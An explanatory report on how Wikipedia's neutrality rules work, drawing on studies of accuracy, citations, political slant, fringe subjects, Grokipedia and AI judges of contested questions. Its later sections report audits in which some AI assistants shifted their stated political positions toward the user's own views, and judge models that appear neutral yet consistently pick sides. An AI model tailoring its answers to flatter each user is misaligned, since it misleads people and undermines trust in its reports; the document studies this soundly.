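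The report's specific examples are more useful. It says that the banned editor removed forensic evidence of the October 7 atrocities, including sexual violence, from the article on the Gaza war, and that nobody has restored it. It also says that an editor moved most of the material on Hamas's antisemitism and human rights abuses into a separate "Criticism of Hamas" article three days after the attacks, when the main article was getting almost a million views a day. Wikipedia's neutrality policy discourages separating material by the viewpoint it supports, so the second complaint has some basis. Editors could test both claims by comparing the old and new versions of the articles with the sources.

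The following month, Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) accused the ADL of running a pressure campaign against the Wikimedia Foundation. Tech for Palestine is a party to the dispute too, since the April 2025 bans arose from activity on its chat server. Even if the ADL ran such a campaign, that would not show whether the passages it complains about are accurate.

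## How accurate and how balanced are the results?

The ADL's complaints concern articles about one conflict, so they are little evidence about the rest of the encyclopedia. To assess the rules more generally, researchers need larger samples and something to compare the articles with. They can ask a specialist to check the year of a battle, but they have no reference answers for contested questions, and Johnson and colleagues point out that no neutral body of writing exists to use instead.

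Researchers can still measure whether articles get settled facts right, whether the cited sources support the text, and how articles treat the sides of a dispute. Good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on the others. An article that cited Larsson for the decimal-point story about spinach would have passed a citation check and still been wrong. An article can also contain only true, well-sourced statements but leave out everything that embarrasses one side.

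### Accuracy on settled facts

The best-known test is Jim Giles's *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, published in Nature in December 2005, which compared science articles in Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. The journal's reporters sent 50 pairs of articles to experts without telling them which encyclopedia each came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors, such as a misunderstanding of an important concept. In the worst pair, on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, a historian of science counted 19 errors in Wikipedia and eight in Britannica.

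Encyclopaedia Britannica published a long rebuttal and demanded a retraction. Nature (2006) refused, but admitted that its staff had not checked whether the reviewers' criticisms were correct. It replied that the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia each text came from, so their mistakes should have affected both equally. This is a good defence of the comparison, but not of the error totals. It also doesn't answer the complaint that some of the Britannica texts came from its yearbook and its student encyclopedia, because hiding a text's origin doesn't correct for comparing different kinds of text.

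Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for statements in Wikipedia that contradict each other, a method that needs no experts because such statements cannot both be true. For example, one article dated a French ducal title to 1515, while a table elsewhere put its creation 23 years earlier. The researchers drew 700 facts at random from a November 2024 copy of the English edition. Their AI system searched for conflicting passages and flagged 44 of the facts. People confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3 percent of the 700, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 5.0 percent.

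The system may have missed some contradictions, so the true share is probably higher. But the share isn't an error rate, because the sampled fact may be the correct one of the two, and some contradictions arise because articles define a term differently. It also leaves out errors that appear only once or that every article repeats. Many of the contradictions are small. In a larger set of 331 contradictions that the same researchers collected, 55 percent concerned numbers, and in 42 percent of those the two numbers, often years, differed by one.

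Even small errors matter to developers who use Wikipedia as an answer key. FEVEROUS, a dataset for testing fact-checking systems, labels each claim according to whether Wikipedia supports it. Semnani and colleagues found that other passages in Wikipedia contradicted 7.3 percent of the claims labelled as supported. A system that found one of those passages and correctly reported the conflict could be marked wrong.

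Editors catch some contradictions themselves. *WikiContradict* (2024) collected about 1,200 articles that editors had tagged as inconsistent. Semnani and colleagues found that editors had since resolved many such cases.

### Do the citations support the text?

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, checked the Wikipedia biographies of 1,485 people. They used an AI model to split the text into almost 150,000 small claims and judge whether there was evidence for each. Of the body-text claims that cited a freely accessible source, 26.5 percent had no support in that source. Of the claims in the articles' openings, 19.3 percent had no support in the rest of the article.

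These figures are high for an encyclopedia that requires a source to "directly support" each statement, but an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false or even unverifiable. The researchers left out printed books and paywalled articles, both of which the verifiability policy accepts as sources. Editors often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover several sentences. Many of the unsupported claims in the articles' openings were dates and places of birth or death that editors hadn't repeated later in the article.

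People also disagreed about what counts as support, even in biographies, which Walden and colleagues chose because they contain mostly simple facts. Before using the model, the researchers judged 160 claims themselves, with two people scoring each. Their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The model's scores matched theirs about as well as theirs matched each other's.

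A source can also become unreliable after an editor cites it. When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its support for the findings, and anyone can look up the retraction without knowing the science. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) followed 845 problematic citations to retracted papers. Editors had removed 55 percent and mentioned the retraction in the text for another 12 percent. The remaining 33 percent were still uncorrected when the researchers collected their data, though some of those retractions may have been recent.

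Johnson and colleagues report that the number of uncited sentences in the English Wikipedia fell steadily over the past ten years.

### Measuring balance

To test due weight directly, a researcher would have to work out how the reliable sources on a subject divide between views, then compare that with the article's coverage. This is laborious and raises the same arguments editors have over which sources count. According to Johnson and colleagues, most quantitative studies therefore measure only an article's tone or wording.

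In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2018) compared 3,918 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia and Britannica, collected in June 2012. They searched the articles for 1,000 phrases that one American party uses more than the other, such as "death tax" for the estate tax. An article's slant is negative if its phrases lean Democratic and positive if they lean Republican. Its bias is the size of the slant, whatever the direction. If one article has a slant of −0.2 and another has a slant of +0.2, their average slant is zero but their average bias is 0.2.

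Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned Democratic, and Wikipedia leaned further. Wikipedia's articles on civil rights, corporations and government were more Democratic than Britannica's, while those on immigration were more Republican. Wikipedia's articles were also more biased overall, but much of this was due to their length. They averaged 4,113 words, against 1,778 for Britannica's, so they had more room for loaded phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased.

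Articles with more revisions were closer to neutral. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with about 0.01 less bias, while doubling the length was associated with about 0.02 more. The most heavily revised articles were about as neutral as Britannica's, but articles with the average number of revisions, 1,924, were still less neutral.

Researchers can use this design without knowing the truth about each topic, but it only measures how the encyclopedias differ, so it misses any lean they share. A score of zero also isn't the same as due weight. If most reliable sources on a law support one party's account, an article that follows them may contain more of that party's phrases.

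Revisions could help because they bring in people who disagree. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, using more than 230,000 articles about politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism or conservatism, and measured how widely the scores varied among each article's editors. Articles with politically mixed editors had higher quality ratings, even after allowing for length, number of edits and number of editors.

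For political articles, a one-unit increase in the spread multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 19. One unit is the difference between a team whose members all score the same and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The spread among all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase of that size would raise the odds by about 12 percent.

Two of the measurements are also rough. The first is the scale of editors' politics, since an editor who writes about conservatism may be one of its critics. When the researchers checked the scale against a survey, they found a correlation of 0.35, based on 28 people, with the party editors identified with. The second is the quality ratings, which came from software that looks at an article's features, and a well-organised article can be wrong. The talk pages are more informative. Mixed groups argued more, lost their tempers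 less and cited Wikipedia's policies more often, as one would expect if the rules help opponents work together.

A language model writes the articles in Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares Grokipedia's biographies of politicians with Wikipedia's, using 1,614 politicians in November 2026. In one example, both describe how Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed an abortion law. Software for classifying political text put the probability that the author supported conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's. The paper also reports that earlier studies found Grokipedia further to the right than Wikipedia and less neutral on politicians.

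*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which covers 1,394 pairs of articles, reports that earlier research found Wikipedia mostly neutral but less so on politics. Evidence that Wikipedia looks more neutral than Grokipedia would be weak evidence that Wikipedia is neutral. Johnson and colleagues warn that a rival encyclopedia may differ from Wikipedia on purpose. They also note that nearly all commercial language models were trained on Wikipedia's text, so a model that rates neutrality may simply favour the style it was trained on.

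### How editors came to read the neutrality rule against fringe views

Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, examined the openings of 63 articles on subjects that people have linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. Steinsson followed each article year by year up to 2020 and placed it on a five-step scale:

1. Editors present the fringe view as normal, without criticism.
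2. They present an open dispute in which A says X and B says Y.
3. They stress the critics' expertise but let supporters reply.
4. They identify the critics' position as the scientific consensus and give supporters a little space.
5. They state the critics' position as fact and give supporters no space.

Articles tended to move up the scale, and none moved down. The early article on homeopathy reported what advocates and critics said about it. By 2020 its first line called homeopathy "pseudoscientific".

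Steinsson argues that this happened because the neutrality rule was ambiguous and opponents of fringe views won the early disputes over its meaning. The Arbitration Committee ruled on conduct in disputes about climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006, and mostly penalised editors who had defended fringe views. Experienced editors, including several opponents of fringe views, helped to write guidelines on reliable sources (2005), fringe theories (2007) and medical sources (2008), which made later arguments easier for those opponents to win. Some of the losing editors were banned for breaking the rules, some left, and others adapted. Each departure made the next dispute more one-sided. Steinsson thinks this is why editors rejected the *Daily Mail* only in 2017, after years of argument. By then, many of those who had blocked earlier attempts to ban sources had gone.

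To test this, Steinsson looked up what happened to editors in a sample of contentious votes. Those who had voted for the more lenient reading were more likely to leave or be banned. Other explanations fit less well. The articles had begun to change long before Donald Trump's election and the Brexit vote in 2016, and newcomers had too little influence to have caused the change.

The change made the homeopathy article more accurate and more faithful to the best medical sources, which looks like a success for the rules. But Steinsson's mechanism doesn't depend on the winners being right. A camp that won its first disputes through persistence or luck would gain the same experience, numbers and influence over new guidelines.

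The critics of homeopathy probably won by more than luck, because they could cite medical journals and the rules favour editors with better publications. Where those publications follow the evidence closely, the article should also become more accurate when the editors who cite them win. This is less certain in politics. Steinsson groups supporters of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories with editors more sympathetic to conservatism in the losing camp, although someone can distrust *The New York Times* on tax policy and still reject homeopathy. All 63 articles concern fringe subjects, so they cannot show whether articles on ordinary political disputes improved when conservative editors left. If Shi and colleagues are right about mixed teams, some of those articles may have got worse.

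Sanger believes that a faction won, and that Wikipedia's talk of consensus "hides legitimate dissent". *Templates and sovereignty* gives him some support, finding that small groups created many of the most important rules in five language editions while claiming to express the community's consensus. This weakens the claim that editors as a whole chose the rules, though a small group can still write good ones.

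### The Holocaust in Poland

In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, Grabowski and Klein (2023) argue that a small group of editors made the English Wikipedia's account of the Holocaust in Poland match the one Polish nationalists prefer. They say its articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles did to save Jews, and blamed Jews for their own persecution. Historical research has found that some Poles did help Jews at great risk, but that antisemitism existed throughout Polish society and violence against Jews was common.

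The two historians compared 25 articles with the scholarship, read nearly 300 talk pages, noticeboard discussions and other background pages, and interviewed editors. This approach can find problems that the larger studies miss. For example, a nationalist historian's book may fully support the sentence that cites it, so a citation audit would find no problem, and neither would a search for Democratic and Republican phrases.

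The case shows another weakness in due weight. From 2015 Poland's government promoted its own view of the war. Its historical institute employed more than 2,500 people, over 400 of them with doctorates, and a 2018 law penalised people who blamed Polish society for Nazi crimes. A government with these powers can increase publications on one side and discourage them on the other without changing the evidence. Editors who only counted publications would then give its view more space.

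Several people disputed the essay, and the website of the Polish Council of Christians and Jews links to replies by Piotr Konieczny, Richard Tylman and an editor called Volunteer Marek (prchiz.pl, 2023). The essay's charge of distortion is easier to defend than its charge of intent. Readers can check a sentence against the scholarship and see in the edit history who wrote it, but intent is much harder to establish because an editor may sincerely believe a nationalist account. Grabowski had already accused Polish nationalists of misusing Wikipedia in a 2020 newspaper article, so he and Klein presumably knew where to look for problems. The 25 articles they examined therefore can't show how common such distortion is, but they are strong evidence that it can last for years on a serious subject despite the rules.

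In The Forward's *New research documents how Wikipedia distorts the Holocaust*, Grabowski said he was shocked by "the small number of individuals needed". Some of the articles had few readers. "Rescue of Jews by Poles during the Holocaust" received at most about 1,700 views a month, compared with nearly 270,000 for "Holocaust". Such articles are likely to attract fewer of the revisions that Greenstein and Zhu linked to lower bias.

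A few people can also shape a prominent article if they arrive early. Prospect's *How Wikipedia gets to define what's true online* (2022) describes Heather Ford's research on Wikipedia's article about Egypt's 2011 revolution. An editor called "Egyptian Liberal" created the article before the street protests began, then persuaded others to expand and promote it.

### Editions with the same rules

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and 126 of them have a neutrality policy. Comparing them shows how the results differ under roughly the same rules but with different editors and sources.

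*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) examined Wikipedia articles on three events in Romanian history in five languages. For the Battle of Posada, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330, the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles shared only two of 119 citations. Some of this difference is harmless, since editors cite books their readers can read. But if Romanian and Hungarian historians disagree about the battle, editors in both countries can give each view the same share of space as their own sources do and still produce incompatible articles.

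*Framing War Across Languages* (2026) describes a broader 2020 study by Oeberst and colleagues, which compared Wikipedia articles on 35 conflicts between groups. Each language edition portrayed its own side as less immoral and less responsible than the other side.

The Croatian and Serbian editions are useful to compare because their editors can largely understand each other's language and so can read many of the same sources. Steinsson notes that the Croatian edition has the same core rules as the English one but treated pseudohistory and anti-gay rhetoric as credible. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) reports that the Serbian edition benefited from having editors with opposing politics. They may have quarrelled more, but no single faction could decide what counted as neutral.

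### What the rules can and cannot take credit for

The Croatian case shows that the core rules are not enough to produce balanced articles. The rules may not fully explain the English edition's early accuracy either. When *Nature* made its comparison in 2005, editors were still lax about sources and had only just begun to write the detailed guidelines. Steinsson notes that many of the earliest editors were scientists or had advanced degrees, especially those working on pages about pseudoscience. These editors may have got the science right mainly because they already knew it.

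The rules are more likely to have caused the improvement in citations, since editors would have had less reason to add them if nobody could remove an unsourced sentence. The rules also give an editor who is outnumbered or unknown something to appeal to. This helps most when the facts are easy to check, as with a retracted paper, and less when editors disagree about what a rule means, as they did over the Gaza article.

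On a disputed subject, the neutrality rule also depends on editors who know the sources and disagree with what others have written. The English edition's most heavily revised political articles had them. The rules don't ensure that an article has such editors, and losing a dispute can drive them away. In an obscure article, a slanted passage can stay until someone who knows the subject happens to read it and is willing to argue.

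## What do AI models do when asked to judge questions on which people disagree?

An AI judge usually works without the opponents who make a Wikipedia editor defend a sentence. When asked a divisive question directly, an AI model often replies that the matter is debatable, but the same model nearly always picks a winner when asked to compare two opposing answers.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. They collected about 900 questions that each have two defensible answers, drawing on ten datasets. Some are moral dilemmas or matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Others concern politics, social customs, unsolved scientific problems, ambiguous language, or what caused an event. Where they had data on people's answers, the researchers generally kept only questions on which no more than 70 percent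 had chosen the same answer.

They tested five models in three roles, and set up the judging role in two ways:

- **Answering.** The model says whether it agrees, disagrees or finds the question debatable. "Debatable" counts as neutral.
- **Judging by score.** Another copy of the model writes a short argument for each side. The judge scores each argument separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores count as neutral.
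- **Judging by comparison.** The judge sees both arguments together and picks the better one or declares a tie.
- **Debating.** Two copies of the model argue for three rounds, and a third copy picks the winner or declares a tie.

The table shows the percentage of neutral results, averaged over the ten datasets.

| Model | Answering | Judging by score | Judging by comparison | Debating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
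| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 61 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 33 | 11 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 38 | 0.3 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 29 | 0.4 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 33 | 13 | 38 |
| Average | 70 | 39 | 6 | 33 |

All five models were much less neutral when they compared two arguments than when they answered questions. The other two columns are less consistent. Claude's average was the same for answering and scoring because two opposite changes cancelled out. It called 90 percent of questions from a website of public debates debatable, but gave equal scores on only 18 percent of them. On puzzles about ambiguous language, it called 17 percent debatable and gave equal scores on 82 percent.

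Equal scores are also weak evidence of neutrality. The judges gave most arguments high marks, and the two sides' scores differed by only about one point on average, so a tie may mean only that both arguments were well written.

### Why do models that answer evenly pick a side as judges?

This is partly because the two roles involve different tasks. The researchers told the judges to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. One essay on parallel universes can be better than another on these criteria even though nobody knows whether parallel universes exist. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges' decisions depended more on reasoning and presentation than on which side an argument took.

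The high rate of neutral answers when models answer questions also depends on offering "debatable" as an option. Without that option, GPT-4o's neutral answers fell from 85 to 31 percent on questions where websites give conflicting evidence, and from 73 to 21 percent on dilemmas about personal conduct. But this cannot explain the whole difference between answering and judging, since the judges could declare a tie but seldom did.

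The judges also often preferred to save more lives in moral dilemmas, and tended to answer "no" when scientific results were mixed, as on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that training models to give balanced answers may have created only "a facade of neutrality". These preferences could also arise because a model writes better arguments for the side it favours and the judge correctly picks the better essay.

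The researchers also found that changing the debaters made little difference to how often a judge declared a tie. This suggests that some models declare ties more readily than others, but it is not evidence that a judge favours the same side whatever the arguments. Researchers could test for that by having many authors argue each side and checking whether the same side keeps winning.

A judge's bias can spread to other models, because developers use judges' preferences to train them. If a judge slightly favours one side of a political question, thousands of its comparisons could push another model in that direction, even if its answers to users describe the question as debatable.

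But a tie is not always the right result. One of the questions is whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and Radharapu and colleagues concede that people may disagree about whether such a question is open. Wikipedia's editors would probably call a tie there false balance. If people split 70 to 30 on a question, a tie doesn't show that one view has a majority, and a judge that always picks the same side leaves out the minority view. Judges that compared arguments picked the same side more consistently than judges that scored them, so their results were further from the spread of human answers. A judge needs other methods to report the spread itself.

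### Disputed marks and unclear rubrics

These five models date from 2023 and 2024. A more recent paper, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), compared 26 AI judges with three human examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. The examiners disagreed about three of the 15 marks, where one gave low scores and the other two gave much higher ones. The AI judges did not divide evenly between these positions, which is not necessarily a fault, since the examiners had split two to one. But two of the AI judges averaged about 4.5 on the disputed marks, which was close to neither position. Their scores look like a compromise, but someone who saw only the 4.5 would not know that the examiners disagreed.

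*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that when a rubric, or written set of criteria, does not settle a case and the judge model must still choose a label, the model's own values determine the label, which nevertheless appears to follow from the rubric. One of the paper's examples is OpenAI's system for measuring political bias, in which a judge model scores ChatGPT's answers. A person who struggled to score a borderline answer might realise that the rubric needed rewriting, but a score alone does not show that the answer was hard to judge. Wikipedia's editors can at least read the talk page to see what others disagreed about.

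### Holding a middle view and declining to give one

A model that says "both sides have a point" may be giving its own opinion or avoiding one. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) distinguished between these in a September audit of six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. In 7,500 conversations, a scripted user usually revealed an opinion on a subject such as abortion, asked for the system's view, and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

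Two AI judges sorted the replies by whether the system presented a view as its own:

- A system *takes a position* if it gives its own view, even a middle one such as "I think both sides have real merit".
- It *refuses* if it says it has no opinions, changes the subject, or lists each side's arguments without endorsing any.
- It *asserts a default* if it states one side as plain fact. Most replies about climate change were of this kind, which resembles a statement in Wikipedia's voice.

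The judges then placed each position or default on a scale from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 meant always illegal and 10 meant always legal. Timoneda did not score refusals as 5, because then a system that refused everybody could get the same average as one that always defended a compromise or one that told liberals and conservatives what each wanted to hear.

GPT-5.5 refused 7 percent of the time on abortion, while the other five systems refused between 76 and 100 percent of the time. When GPT-5.5 answered, it averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else.

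The audit also compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. Among replies that took a position, Grok 3 gave strongly liberal users an average of 9.2, while Grok 4.3 gave them an average below 5. With refusals counted as 5, the average score changed much less, from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3.

On climate change, four systems gave practically the same answer to everybody. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.6 out of 10, close to the scientific consensus, when the user revealed no opinion, but only 6.8 when the user was strongly sceptical. A Wikipedia article may be biased, but readers with different politics at least see the same text and can argue about it.

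Some of these results rest on few answers. Claude, for example, took a position on abortion in only 65 scored replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were also the two judges, though the main results held when Timoneda used either judge alone. The judges agreed on 94 percent of replies, and in a sample of 700, their ratings correlated at 0.74 with a human coder's.

By this test, Wikipedia editors "refuse" on contested questions when they follow the neutrality policy, because they must attribute each view to the people who hold it. A high refusal rate is therefore not a failure by Wikipedia's standards. But the "refuses" category includes both careful accounts of who believes what and replies that change the subject. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check whether a reply describes each side accurately and in proportion, and perhaps whether people on both sides approve of it.

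### Can models apply Wikipedia's neutrality rules?

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether models could recognise biased wording when given the neutrality policy. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium to label 300 passages from Wikipedia's edit history as biased or neutral. Half were passages that an editor had changed for not being neutral, and half were editors' rewrites of such passages.

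The best combination of model and instructions was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Including the policy's text made no significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 called too many passages biased, and Mistral-Medium called too many neutral.

The models often relied on strong words to judge whether a passage was neutral. One passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 objected that this stated an opinion as fact, although the sentence attributed the word to the advertisement rather than using it in Wikipedia's voice.

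The task is hard for people too. In an earlier study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, people identified the biased word in a Wikipedia edit only 37 percent of the time. The answer key is also imperfect, because it treats whatever the editor wrote as neutral. One editor changed "can treat" to "treats" in a statement about the conditions a herbal medicine clinic treats, which made it sound more certain. GPT-4's version, "claims to treat", was arguably closer to the neutrality policy.

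GPT-4 did better at rewriting passages that editors had already identified as biased. It removed 79 percent of the words that editors had removed, but only 37 percent of the words it removed were ones that editors had also removed, and it added more words than it cut. When 147 Americans compared pairs of rewrites without being told who had written them, they chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70 percent of the time. They also found it more fluent, which may have influenced their judgement of neutrality.

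GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three models, all from 2023 or early 2024, so current models can probably beat 64 percent. But even a perfect score would not show that a model can apply the whole neutrality policy, because the test covered only wording, which a model can assess without reading any sources. A model could remove every loaded adjective from an article and still give one view far more than its due weight.

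### Grokipedia

xAI's Grok models choose Grokipedia's sources and write its articles. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit the articles. Elon Musk promised that Grokipedia would contain "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth", which Wikipedia's editors do not claim to offer.

Much of the first version came from Wikipedia rather than Grok. According to *What did Elon change?*, 56 percent of the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice had also copied from it. One, on an Indian power station, repeated Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996". But articles without the notice generally differed more from Wikipedia, and half of them had an outline at least 4.6 times as long as Wikipedia's.

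Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's editors consider a smaller share of them generally reliable (7.7 percent, against 12.7 percent for Wikipedia) and a larger share generally unreliable (5.4 percent, against 2.9 percent). Grokipedia cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times, while the matching Wikipedia articles never did.

This comparison favours Wikipedia because its editors are expected to follow their own list. One of the paper's two authors also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service. But Wikipedia also did better on reliability ratings from outside Wikipedia. Sites that scored at least 0.6 out of 1 received 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's.

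Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025) later updated the comparison in *Epistemic Substitution* with 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles collected in September 2026. Academic work and journalism made up a smaller share of citations in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, while think tanks, campaign groups and material posted by ordinary internet users made up a larger share. The finding about academic work seems to contradict *What did Elon change?*, which found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most cited sites and two among Wikipedia's. But Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work instead of the website that hosted it, so a scholarly book on Google Books counted as academic. They also used a later version of Grokipedia and a much smaller set of articles.

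Different sources are not necessarily worse. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) argues that Wikipedia could still learn from Grokipedia because AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. Wikipedia's editors could use these details if they checked the sources first.

Grokipedia's readers depend on Grok to correct mistakes. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) describes a test in which the legal publication Lawfare suggested adding that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other people had already suggested the same edit, and some of their requests had been "in review" since the day after the sale. Guyot's *Grokipedia ne répond plus* (2026) reported in August that Grokipedia had apparently not changed any article since April 24 and that xAI had given no explanation.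 By September 30, Grok had started checking some articles and processing suggestions again, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). In the meantime, readers could report an error but could not remove it themselves, which they could have done on Wikipedia.

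## How can an AI judge report a spread of opinion, and how is it checked?

To report a spread of opinion, an AI judge has to produce an opinion distribution, which is the share of a stated group that gives each possible answer, such as 70 percent for one view and 30 percent for another. A judge that can only pick a winner or declare a tie cannot do this. Researchers have three main ways to get a distribution from a model.

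One way to get a spread of opinion from an AI judge is to read the model's probabilities. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and some developers let users see these numbers. If a model must answer a question with "A" for yes or "B" for no, it might give A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and count the answers, which can vary because the model picks its words partly at random. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes doing this with five answers per question, or with five differently worded versions of the question. Five answers can be too few to show a division. If a model answers "yes" 70 percent of the time, all five answers will be the same about 17 percent of the time.

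The third way is to ask the model to estimate how opinion divides within a named group. If asked how much people trust vaccines, it might answer that 70 percent trust them a lot, 20 percent somewhat, 5 percent not much and 5 percent not at all.

Only the third method produces a forecast about people. The other two measure the model's uncertainty about its own answer. A model may be unsure of a date that all historians agree on, or always give the same answer to a question that divides the public. Repeated sampling doesn't help with this, because it only estimates probabilities that a developer could have read directly.

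Researchers often tell the model to answer as a typical member of some group, such as American Democrats. The probabilities still describe the model's confidence about one person's answer. If 60 percent of Democrats agree with a statement, "agree" is the best guess for a typical Democrat, and a model that estimates this correctly may choose it almost every time. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that earlier studies found such probabilities much more concentrated on a few answers than real opinion is. It also cites work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found that percentages stated by the model came closer to people's answers than either its probabilities or a string of answers it wrote in one go.

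### Does a model's uncertainty follow human disagreement?

An AI judge's own uncertainty could still be useful if it rose on items people disagree about. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

They mainly studied how to choose between two answers. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 9 normally reports its most likely score and discards the rest. Suppose it gives the first answer a 55 percent chance of a 7 and a 45 percent chance of an 8, and the second a 55 percent chance of a 7 and a 45 percent chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, so the judge declares a tie. The averages are 7.45 and 6.55, which favour the first answer. In 92 of 120 comparisons of the two methods, covering four models, the average matched human preferences better than the most likely score did.

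The judge's probabilities therefore contain information that its written score leaves out. To test whether they reflect human disagreement, the researchers took 961 comparisons, each judged by several people, and correlated the spread of the people's judgements with the spread of the model's probabilities. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the comparisons by the model's uncertainty gave the same order as ranking them by human disagreement, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. For GPT-4o the correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on how the researchers set up the judging. For Llama 3.1 8B it was similar when the model scored answers, but about zero when it ranked them.

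On a second dataset, in which several people rated each of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.36 for correctness, 0.32 for coherence, 0.24 for helpfulness, and practically zero for complexity and verbosity. These correlations could help a little in finding the items most likely to divide people, but they are much too weak for anyone to read a judge's 70 to 30 split as a 70 to 30 split among people.

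The spread also depends on things other than opinion. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 99, it gave multiples of five an average probability of 0.036 each, but the numbers next to them only 0.002, so part of the spread came from a tendency to favor round numbers. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score narrowed the spread in every setup. In one, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the end of an explanation, the model has settled on one line of argument, which determines the score. This makes the score probabilities less useful when a model reasons at length before answering. Running the judge many times might recover some of the variation, since each run could follow a different line of argument, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

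Later results mostly agree. In *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (2026), Ehara had two larger models sort 10,004 English sentences into six levels of difficulty, and checked whether a low probability for the chosen level predicted that a human expert had chosen a different one. The probabilities scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This test is slightly different, because a judge can differ from an expert even where the experts agree with each other. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) describes work by Ni and colleagues, who found across several tasks that models generally predict human disagreement poorly.

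However, an explicit "hard to say" option may convey human uncertainty better than the probabilities do. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models and three human annotators answered questions on which they could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say". The models chose that option on the same kinds of question where the annotators hesitated. For most models, the most common mismatch was that the model chose it when a person gave a definite answer. The option still does not show how people's opinions are divided.

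### Measuring the distance between two distributions

To check a forecast, researchers compare it with the answers that people gave. A simple measure is the total variation distance. If *p* is the share of people who chose an option and *q* is the share that the model forecast, the distance is half the sum of the differences over all *n* options:

TV = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

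It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. Halving the sum prevents double counting, because every person wrongly added to one option is missing from another.

Total variation ignores the order of the options. If 20 percent of people move from "strongly agree" to "agree", the distance is the same as if they had moved to "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance accounts for the order by multiplying the share of people that has to move by the number of steps it moves. Dividing the result by the largest possible number of steps puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

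Suppose that a survey finds the first row of this table, and that three forecasters produce the others:

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Total variation | Wasserstein (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Forecast A | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Forecast B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
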